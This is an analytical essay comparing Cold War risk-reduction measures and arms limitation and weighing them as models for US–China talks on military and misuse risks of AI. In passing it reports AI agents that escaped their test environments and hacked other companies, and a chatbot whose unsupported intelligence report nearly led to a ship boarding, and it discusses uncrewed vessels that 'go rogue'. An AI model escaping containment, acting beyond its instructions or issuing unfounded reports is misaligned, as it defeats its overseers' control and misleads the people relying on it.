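# Risk reduction or arms limitation: two Cold War models for US–China talks on AI

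## How Cold War risk reduction differed from arms limitation

Arms control is any cooperation between rivals to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union practiced two forms of it, risk reduction and arms limitation. To reduce risk, from 1963 they set up emergency communication links, agreed on rules for warships that met at sea and gave each other notice of missile launches. In 1972 they added arms limitation, which put ceilings on the missiles themselves. Many arms-control scholars and think-tank authors now propose that the United States and China start their AI talks with risk reduction and leave ceilings for later. Whether the Cold War supports that advice depends on how the two forms worked and how each came about.

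### Two models, four questions

Risk reduction measures lower the chance of war by accident, misreading or loss of control without capping what either side may own. Arms limitation agreements ban weapons, or cap or cut their number or quality.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. For Ifri (2021), a French foreign-policy institute, risk reduction covers any measure that makes nuclear use less likely through better communication, predictability and restraint, and "restraint" could include many caps. Wan (2020), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, observed that governments do not agree on what the term means. Sokov, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Risk Reduction*, use "arms control" to mean only limitation. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, divides limitation into agreements that restrict arsenals and agreements that shrink them, and treats confidence-building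 measures (steps such as exchanging information that make a rival's actions easier to read) as a separate category. A definition based on ownership is easier to apply than most of these, because a reader can check each clause of a treaty against it.

Risk reduction regulates conduct and information, such as how close a destroyer may pass to an aircraft carrier or how many hours before a missile test one side must notify the other, whereas arms limitation regulates the stock of weapons. This difference largely determines what each side must check to verify that the other is keeping an agreement. A captain can tell immediately when another vessel nearly rams his ship, and each side's sensors can detect the other's unannounced missile tests. Counting missile silos across a closed country is much harder because it requires either inspectors on the ground or satellites overhead.

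An arms ceiling requires a government to give up weapons it might have built, while a risk reduction measure leaves procurement plans in place but takes away some of a navy's freedom of maneuver and some of a government's secrecy. Sokov and colleagues think risk reduction measures are easier to negotiate because they require only small changes in operating procedure and none in military posture, research or acquisition.

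A limitation treaty fails when one side builds past the ceiling, or when the other side believes it has but cannot prove it. A risk reduction measure such as a hotline fails when one side does not answer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its defense ministry refused calls from the Pentagon for several months. Both sides notice such a failure at once, but it tends to happen during the crisis they built the channel for.

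### The hotline and the notices

A hotline is a direct communication link between governments or militaries, kept ready for a crisis. The Soviet Union had proposed better communication between heads of government before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but would not agree to it separately from a wider program, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. That December, the United States offered the Geneva disarmament conference a list of measures, including communication links, that governments could adopt together or one at a time. The two governments signed the hotline memorandum on June 20, 1963.

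The original hotline connected telegraph terminals in Washington and Moscow by a cable through Europe, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. In 1971 the governments agreed to move it to satellites, which took until 1978. They added fax in the 1980s and e-mail in 2007. They first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Counting the crises in which it carried messages would prove little about its effect, since nobody knows what the leaders would have done without them. In a famous false alarm in the mid-1990s, the Russian warning system identified a Norwegian research rocket as the possible start of an American attack, and the command system for Russia's strategic forces activated. Sokov and colleagues report that the Russians resolved the matter internally and did not need to contact Washington.

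Notifications deal with that problem earlier, by telling the other side about a launch, exercise, accident or malfunction that it could misread. The first important set came in the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* of September 30, 1971, usually called the accidents agreement. Each side pledged to maintain the safeguards it considered necessary against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each also agreed to notify the other at once if an accident or unexplained incident created a risk of nuclear war, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would leave its own territory in the other's direction. They would use the hotline for urgent messages. The agreement has no expiry date and remains in force. Its pledge on safeguards is the weakest part, because each government judges its own safeguards and neither can inspect the other's.

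The 1971 agreement also left gaps, because it required no notice of missiles fired inside the Soviet Union or away from the United States. The launch notification agreement of May 31, 1988 closed these gaps. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and area of impact for every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM).

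Under an agreement of September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and both centers opened in April 1988. Their staffs exchange routine notices and have no part in managing crises. They use their own link, separate from the hotline, which remains reserved for heads of government. The centers have stayed in use even though Russia suspended New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, in 2023 and the notices under that treaty stopped. Sokov and colleagues record that in November 2024 the United States used the centers to announce a Minuteman III test, and Russia used them to announce its launch of an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

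### Rules for warships

An incident agreement sets rules for how forces behave when they encounter each other and provides for regular meetings to review what went wrong. It aims to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict starts or widens through error or misreading without either side choosing it. The model is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 25, 1972.

The history of the U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement begins with two collisions in the Sea of Japan, where different Soviet destroyers struck the USS Walker on May 10 and 11, 1967. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, proposed that the government consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. The Johnson administration preferred talks and offered them in April 1968. Moscow did not accept until November 1970, according to a paper by the naval historian David Winkler in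 the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Naval staffs then settled the text quickly, in two nine-day sessions, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to the practical character of the talks and the absence of publicity.

The hard point was distance. The Soviet delegation wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft of the two sides. The Americans refused, because such limits would hinder their intelligence collection and might set a precedent for negotiations on the law of the sea. The final text therefore consists of general rules, which Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, goes through article by article:

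- Ships keep well clear of each other, do not maneuver so as to hinder a formation, and stay out of the way of vessels that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
- Ships on surveillance duty keep a distance that avoids any risk of collision.
- Nobody simulates an attack, launches objects toward a passing ship or shines a light on its bridge.
- Aircraft approach with caution and perform no aerobatics over ships.
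- Each side warns mariners and airmen in advance of dangerous activity on the high seas.

Ships in sight of each other also use agreed signals, such as a code that means a vessel is doing oceanographic work. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

Delegations from the two navies met every year to review complaints under the Incidents at Sea agreement. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes the worst-timed of these meetings. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The chief of naval operations considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser,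 M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to seek redress for such violations and that a delay would let the Soviets claim a breach of the agreement. The Americans attended but skipped the lavish entertainment, and their hosts repeatedly told them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement's entry into force. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Pedrozo, a former navy lawyer, is no enthusiast for the model, since he opposes a similar agreement with China. But he takes the figures second-hand from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired admiral, and doesn't define an incident.

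Even a better count of incidents would not show what caused the decline. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) shows that incidents had already dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before any talks. They rose again in 1970, the year of Okean 70, a Soviet exercise with more than 200 vessels, so a comparison of 1974 with the years just before the signing may start near a peak. Redden and Saunders also name three developments that pushed both navies toward restraint: fear that an incident would escalate, the growth of Soviet surveillance to the point where each side had spy ships the other could harass, and détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s. Any of these could have made captains more careful without a signed agreement. The Soviet Navy also had its own reason for restraint, as one of its officers confided to an American delegate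 during the talks that some of its new commanders, in their early thirties, lacked the maturity and ship-handling skill for the job. A raw count also doesn't adjust for how often the fleets met, and Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, attributes a later increase in contact to changes in American policy.

The more persuasive evidence comes from episodes in which a complaint under the agreement was followed by a change in behavior. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out." The Soviets stopped interfering. Navy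 Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that American pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints at a review. These are the recollections of American participants, who had some reason to be pleased with their work, but they link specific protests to specific results, which an annual total cannot do.

The agreement was also limited to the high seas. In February 1988, two American warships went outside that limit to contest a Soviet claim to waters off Crimea. As they sailed through those waters, two Soviet warships rammed them.

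### Ceilings and satellites

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The SALT I Interim Agreement covered offensive missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty covered defenses against them.

The protocol in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* limited the United States to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62. Each side had to retire an older launcher for every one it added above a baseline of 656 for the Americans and 740 for the Soviets. The agreement set no numerical limit on land-based missiles, but Article I barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. The agreement was to last five years. It limited launchers, not warheads, and permitted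 modernization. The delegations could not agree on what made a missile "heavy," and they left mobile launchers for later talks.

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas with up to 100 launchers in each, plus 15 at test ranges. It also banned the development and testing of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems.

The ceilings were less restrictive than they looked, at least for the United States. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes on the agreement, conceded that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers anyway. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, so a freeze restricted its program more, though the notes acknowledged that the Soviets might not have planned to build more ICBMs either.

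Both documents relied on "national technical means," chiefly satellites, because neither side would have to admit anyone to its territory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) stresses that each side promised not to interfere with the other's verification. Article V of the Interim Agreement also forbids deliberate concealment. Disputes still arose, and *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, lists a group of new launch-control silos among the alleged Soviet breaches. The Interim Agreement prohibited new silos for missiles but not for command posts, and a satellite photograph does not settle which of the two a silo is for.

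### Where the line blurs

Some agreements combined arms limitation with risk reduction. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, grew out of a framework with a ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles for each side. It also required each side to announce certain missile launches, and the 1988 agreement later went beyond that requirement. SALT I limited arms, but it also included a rule of conduct that banned blinding satellites, and it required notice when a side dismantled old launchers. The distinction still holds if it is applied to individual clauses rather than whole treaties. Notice of dismantling is part of arms limitation because it helps the other side check a ceiling, while notice of a launch reduces risk by keeping the other side from mistaking a test for an attack.

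Bans on conduct that also restrict capability are harder to classify. The August 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water does not cap stockpiles, but it makes some warheads harder to develop. Because arms limitation includes limits on quality, the treaty counts as limitation, though only just. Fixed distances at sea would have restricted only conduct, but the United States rejected them because they would have limited its intelligence gathering. A measure can therefore leave every ship and missile in place and still take away something a military values. The 2024 American and Chinese pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use is hard to classify for the same reason.

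### Which came first

A common reading of this history has risk reduction come first and open the way to caps. The dates are less tidy.

| Date | Risk reduction | Arms limitation |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline | |
| August 1963 | | Partial test ban |
| April 1968 | US offers talks on naval incidents | |
| November 1969 | | SALT talks open |
| November 1970 | Soviet Union accepts naval talks | |
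| September 30, 1971 | Accidents agreement; hotline upgrade | |
| May 25, 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | |
| May 26, 1972 | | SALT I and ABM Treaty |
| June 1979 | Launch notices within SALT II | SALT II |
| September 1987 | Risk Reduction Centers | |
| December 1987 | | Treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles |
| May 1988 | Launch notification agreement | |

Only the hotline clearly fits the reading that risk reduction came before arms limitation, and it preceded SALT I by nearly nine years. The accords of September 1971 came out of the SALT talks, and in May 1972 the negotiators assigned any consultations under the accidents agreement to the SALT delegations until a permanent commission was ready. The sea agreement preceded SALT I by one day. Its first round of talks fell in the same week in October 1971 as the announcement of Nixon's visit to Moscow, and an article for the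 U.S. Naval Institute describes it as "shoehorned" into the summit. Redden and Saunders reverse the usual order, writing that the naval agreement followed the breakthroughs on nonproliferation and the opening of limitation talks, and then added to the momentum. The risk reduction centers created in 1987 were also tied to arms limitation, since their first business included notices under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

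Sokov and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agreement "developed in parallel," with risk reduction often improving the prospects of limitation. Wan likewise describes the risk reduction agreements as a complement to the growing body of treaties. The dates fit these descriptions better than an account in which one kind of agreement followed the other. The record suggests that risk reduction agreements were quicker to negotiate. About six months passed between the American paper of December 1962 and the hotline, and the naval agreement took eighteen days of negotiation, compared with two and a half years for SALT I. However, the Soviet Union had first left the American offer of naval talks unanswered for thirty-one months.

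Political conditions probably explain much of that wait. Sokov and colleagues find that risk reduction is more likely when neither side is trying to overturn the existing order by force and each believes this of the other. Fear can also lead to risk reduction. The Stockholm Document of 1986 obliged the two blocs in Europe to announce large military exercises and admit inspectors, and the key negotiations on it took place in the tensest years of the late Cold War.

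## The argument for starting AI talks with accidents and miscalculation

The Cold War record does not tell Washington and Beijing where to begin, since risk reduction and arms limitation mostly grew up side by side. Authors who want AI talks to open with accidents and miscalculation therefore need reasons that hold for AI itself. Their case rests on three premises:

1. AI systems can cause a crisis that neither side wants, or widen one.
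2. Both governments have an interest in preventing this even while they compete.
3. They can negotiate measures against it despite their distrust, because such measures cap nothing and need little verification.

Much of this work comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank. The shortest version of the argument is CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), in which Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler call military AI "the most tractable issue" of the AI topics the two governments could discuss.

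### How AI could start an unwanted crisis

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) how military AI could cause accidents and miscalculation. A human officer can interpret guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," and can disregard an order that no longer fits the situation. An autonomous vessel follows its program, so its commanders have in effect decided in advance what it will do in situations they did not foresee. If its radio link is down, they cannot call it back when the political situation changes. Two such machines may also react to each other in ways that neither designer expected, as trading algorithms have done in financial markets. And if a drone fires on a ship, the other side cannot tell whether a president meant it as a signal or the software failed.

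Horowitz and Scharre admit that commanders have always had imperfect control over human forces too. Their claim that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance is now out of date. AI agents now work from broad instructions, and the newer worry is that agents carry out these instructions in ways nobody asked for. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, mentions agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 and hacked other companies.

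The most telling case so far was reported by CNN in September 2026 and retold by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). That spring, an intelligence analyst with American special operations forces used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship, until a senior analyst reread the report and found its claim unsupported. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter. If the account is right, the danger came from people believing a chatbot's report, and no autonomous weapon was involved.

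CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Stokes, Colin Kahl and two colleagues, names three factors that determine how risky a use of AI is: the role of humans, how far the AI is a single point of failure, and whether it favors attack or defense. The paper is about nuclear weapons, but its first two factors also fit the cargo ship case. One faulty report was nearly enough to carry the operation through, and a person was still able to stop it.

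Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives more weight to the opposing view than he and Scharre did. He thinks the evidence is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. Militaries want weapons that work, and they dislike giving up control of them. Faster detection of a missile launch could also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects the danger to vary with how much people trust the technology. They first rely on a new technology too much, as in the cargo ship case, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about as much as it deserves.

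He also expects governments that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with AI. He adds in a footnote that a country with a larger arsenal may therefore feel less need for dangerous automation, which complicates the case for arms limitation.

A crisis does not necessarily lead to war. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, concedes in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that few major wars have started by accident. He thinks the United States and China run a higher risk than that record suggests, because an incident would probably happen in waters that China considers its own and the two militaries had not been using their emergency links. Striking first is also an advantage in missile warfare at sea, so each side would have reason to act before it knew what had happened. The cargo ship is evidence for the first premise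 where crises are concerned, but the premise rests on arguments like Shugart's when applied to wars.

### A shared interest, up to a point

Stokes and Remler argue that American and Chinese interests align on few topics as closely as on avoiding unintended escalation. Mutual distrust over COVID-19 and China's surveillance of dissidents hinders talks about the misuse of AI, and competition between companies hinders talks about commercial AI. Shugart notes that Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" of a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre cite Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel who called for confidence-building measures on military AI in February 2020 and used the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as his example.

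But a government can fear an accidental war and still not want to make its rival's patrols safer. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, writes that Chinese officials seem to treat military links as a reward for good American behavior, and that they raise the perception of risk to discourage American operations near China. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, cite a statement in a 2023 Chinese working paper that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management." They read this as a complaint about American naval patrols, since nobody would need rules for encounters if the ships stayed away.

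In 1972 the Soviet Union had spy ships of its own to protect, but American and Chinese forces are most likely to clash near China. The risk of a clash there is bad for both sides, but it also gives Beijing leverage. The two countries clearly share an interest in preventing accidental war, but they only partly share an interest in preventing the accidents themselves.

### Agreeing without trust

Kühn and Williams define their approach, "behavioral arms control," as informal initiatives that reduce military risk by focusing on actions that can lead to escalation instead of on capabilities. Governments could act through joint or unilateral declarations, which would spare an American president a treaty fight in Congress. They think this approach suits China, which refuses to start from verifiable limits on its nuclear forces but already exchanges missile launch notices with Russia. They also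 hope it would bring Beijing recognition as a responsible great power.

They acknowledge that this approach has a weakness. Somebody has to decide which behavior is responsible, and so far the United States and its allies have written most of the lists. Their proposals also go beyond behavior to arms limitation. One of their models is the reciprocal cuts in tactical nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War, and they suggest that both countries limit production of the material for warheads.

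On verification, the case for starting with conduct is stronger. Nobody can inspect an autonomous vessel's code from outside, which would defeat most limits on autonomy, but Horowitz and Scharre note that other navies can watch what the vessel does. Shugart sorts the possibilities in detail:

| Another navy can check | Another navy cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| A vessel's position, speed and movements | Whether a person or software is steering it |
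| Its lights, markings and broadcasts | How its makers programmed it to respond to an attack |
| Whether it carries visible weapons, in some cases | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |
| Whether it follows agreed rules in routine encounters | Which government or company operates it |

Shugart concludes that agreements should stick to the left-hand column and include verification because trust is so low. This corrects the third premise, since measures of this kind do need checking, although each side can do most of it by watching the other. Shugart warns that China tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger party and wants trust to come first, while Western governments hope to build trust through the measures.

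Measures that set no limits on weapons can still have drawbacks. Horowitz points out that sharing information may reveal capabilities, or help a rival make its AI more reliable and therefore more effective in war. He would prefer to share techniques that improve only safety, such as the electronic locks used on nuclear weapons, but admits that nobody yet knows how that would work for AI.

An agreement that requires little of either side can still take a long time to reach. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) observe in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each government favored this for its own reasons, so the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. According to Stokes and Remler, the agreement still took "a year of grinding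 diplomacy."

### A collision between two drones

Stokes and Remler ask what happens when an autonomous drone ship from one country collides with one from another. For example, an American surveillance vessel that has lost its radio link might strike and sink a Chinese one at night near Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea.

Something close to the first half of this has already happened. In 2026 a sea drone from a small Californian company sailed close to a Chinese warship in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). A Ukrainian summary of the same Reuters reporting, InternetUA's *Американський морський дрон наблизився до китайського есмінця* (2026), gives the date as June 16 and the drone's price as about $240,000. The ship was a guided-missile destroyer, and China's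 foreign ministry warned that close approaches to Chinese naval vessels could lead to accidents.

In the first hours after the collision, Beijing would most want to know whether anyone had ordered it. It would also need to know whether the American vessel was armed, whether others were nearby, and whether it belonged to the navy, a contractor or a private company. Washington might know little more. Its operators would have to find out whether the vessel had followed its program, malfunctioned or been jammed. They would also have to check whether other vessels with the same software were about to do the same thing, and whether those vessels could still be recalled.

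Both sides would need each other's tracking data to reconstruct the collision. Even if they agreed on where it happened, they would disagree about whose waters it was in. Reuters' *China Sends Naval Forces to Monitor US Warship Near Disputed Shoal* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China's military said an American warship had "illegally" entered waters around a disputed shoal. Washington also couldn't count on a quick exchange of facts. According to The Maritime Executive's *After One Year, China Acknowledges Fatal South China Sea Collision*, Chinese officials apparently took a year to acknowledge a deadly collision near Scarborough Shoal between a Chinese warship and a Chinese coast guard cutter.

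The existing rules on military encounters would not help much with uncrewed vessels. The two countries signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014 and added a supplement on aircraft in 2015. There is also a multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Shugart finds that the memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships, and that the Code excludes them too. The memorandum includes guidance against shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but none on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. It also forbids each side to salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but this may not protect a sunken drone. A hail to a drone on the usual radio frequencies might reach nobody. The general regulations for preventing collisions also need new provisions on lights, sound signals, distress calls and the duties of a master who is not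 aboard.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested studying an "autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 naval agreement, but they did not recommend adopting one. It would include rules for how autonomous vessels and aircraft behave, notices before either side deploys them in disputed areas, and military consultations, possibly with a hotline for live incidents. They also discuss using paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a vessel is, and closing some areas to autonomous vessels. Ideally, no country would gain by breaking the rules. For example, if every country's drones fired only when fired upon, and everyone knew it, countries would have a reason not to shoot first.

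Shugart proposes more specific clauses: shared radio frequencies, a ban on blinding sensors or control systems, a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, and a way to announce that a vessel has "gone rogue" and no longer obeys commands. He would begin with a unilateral American declaration and then seek small amendments to agreements already in force.

In the Scarborough case, the announcement would help most if the Americans sent it when the link failed, because the same message an hour after the collision would look like an excuse. Agreed rules of movement would let both sides judge the tracks by the same standard, and an explicit salvage clause might keep the two navies from racing to the wreck. But no clause could show Beijing whether a person had given the order, and a government that wanted to ram a ship could announce a malfunction first.

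The main limit of such an agreement is that it may not prevent deliberate acts. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it. Shugart writes that these maneuvers would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Better wording would extend the agreement to uncrewed aircraft, but he doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented the collision, since a state that wants to violate an agreement can do so.

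Horowitz still favored the proposal in 2026, but thought it would work best in peacetime. Shugart's scenario exercises support this view. In a full crisis, both sides might drop the rules, because destroying a drone kills nobody and so lets a government show resolve with less at stake. A rule that protected drones as strictly as crewed ships would remove that option.

### Brookings and the turn to misuse

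*A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published in January 2024 by the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, started from a position close to that of CNAS. In it, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass considered giving up military AI unachievable and proposed setting limits on its acceptable uses. Both countries would work toward common expectations for testing AI systems before fielding them. An understanding that only humans can decide on a nuclear launch would be an early win. Webster and Hass wanted to keep chip export controls and Chinese domestic surveillance out of the talks because either issue would derail them.

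That April, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, by Hass and Colin Kahl, described five years of Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) with Tsinghua University. The participants had agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons months before the two presidents did. They had also begun a glossary, whose first six terms included "autonomous weapons systems." For that term, they chose to compare the two governments' published definitions rather than write a shared one. An autonomous incidents agreement would need at least a working definition of what it covers. Hass and Kahl wanted the official talks to address unintended military escalation, as well as AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and the release of dangerous pathogens.

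By 2026 those last concerns had moved to the center. In Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from May, Kyle Chan of Brookings makes three proposals:

- nonbinding safety guidelines for advanced models, so that criminals and terrorists cannot simply turn to whichever country's models are least restricted;
- limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, such as typical prompts and the kinds of groups behind them;
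- an emergency hotline for AI incidents.

Chan thinks neither government is likely to accept binding limits on its own military AI, though Xi may want an official dialogue about it.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July, have more modest aims. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. The experts would discuss cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and models whose errors could cripple critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for talks that would place some constraints on both countries' AI. They also think the analyst Paul Triolo expects too much in suggesting a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. Red lines might come later, once the exchange had restored some trust. Even a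 technical exchange can go wrong. By their account, the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks of May 2024, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade.

The Cold War measures did not address these dangers. They managed encounters between the forces of two governments, and even the 1971 pledge against unauthorized use concerned weapons that a government held. A terrorist using an AI model is not party to a hotline between governments. A model that gives bad advice to a power company is a domestic safety problem unless somebody mistakes the result for an attack. Chan's hotline does resemble the old ones in one way, since a call could establish that criminals, rather than the other government, were behind a cyberattack. His guidelines and information sharing rest on a different argument, that the same people could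 harm both countries. That may well be a good reason to cooperate, but the history of the hotline and the naval agreement gives it little support.

### Kimmel's poll

Stokes and Remler think distrust makes misuse the harder subject, while the Brookings authors, writing in 2026, would start with misuse. Kimmel, a fellow at the research organization GovAI, put a similar question to two groups of experts and published the results in September 2026. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six were participants in Track II dialogues on AI safety. Each rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and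 Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could happen. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

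Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value. Three concerned misuse: the help AI models could give people seeking chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. The fourth was resuming talks on nuclear risk. This gives some support to Stokes and Remler's argument, but none of the four topics was about encounters between conventional forces, such as a collision at sea.

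Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter. With seven raters, a single former official who changed a score from 2 to 4 would move the group's average by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the officials through professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so neither group is a random sample of its field. The officials' pessimism may reflect hard experience or which former colleagues Kimmel knew. The Track II participants had already chosen to spend time on such talks. The panel of former negotiators came entirely from the American side, so its feasibility scores are American guesses about what Beijing would accept.

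## Whether crisis channels work between Washington and Beijing

Kimmel's former officials had to guess what Beijing would accept, but China's record with crisis channels is known. It has agreed to several with the United States and then not responded on them when a crisis came. This is a serious practical objection to starting AI talks with risk reduction, because a channel does not reduce risk if one side ignores it in an emergency.

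### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have two publicly known hotlines. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) dates the Beijing–Washington line to 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link between the militaries to 2008. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, American officials tried the Beijing–Washington line both times and got no answer. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote that draft after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026.

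The military hotline, called the Defense Telephone Link, did no better. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues in retaliation for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. It never formally suspended the hotline but left it unused. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry did not take a call from the Pentagon. The two countries' defense ministers did not meet again until May 31, 2024, 18 months after their previous meeting (Liang and Kuramitsu 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). The hotline is slow even in calm times because either side must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

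All four failures came during a public quarrel in which Beijing wanted to show displeasure. Not answering was a way to do that, so better equipment would not have helped. This fits Shugart's observation that Chinese officials treat military links as a reward for good American behavior.

Ruhl also describes a case where the military link reportedly worked. In 2020 American defense officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, allegedly assured his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack were coming. Ruhl points out that most crisis communication is secret. The public record probably makes the channels look worse than they are, because a government complains about an unanswered call but has little reason to publicize one that eased tensions. But it would take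 many secret successes to outweigh the silence in 1999 and 2001, when people had died and the facts were in dispute.

Promises about conduct have also caused disputes. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials later accused China of breaking the pledge, which China denied. The two sides can disagree about who carried out a computer intrusion, whereas after a collision at sea both navies can at least compare the ships' tracks.

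China has also declined to take up new measures. In November 2023 the United States proposed missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline and rules to keep the two countries' space activities from interfering with each other. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate in May 2024 that China had given no substantive response and had refused a follow-up meeting. None of the three proposals would have capped weapons, so China's refusal to take them up counts against the idea that Beijing will accept a measure just because it doesn't limit arsenals.

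### Chinese reasons for distrust

Chinese commentators also distrust American motives for talking about AI. Before the September summit, commentators in Chinese state media argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced (Asia Times, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that China sees a "zero sum" American mindset as the main problem. American export controls on chips reinforce this view.

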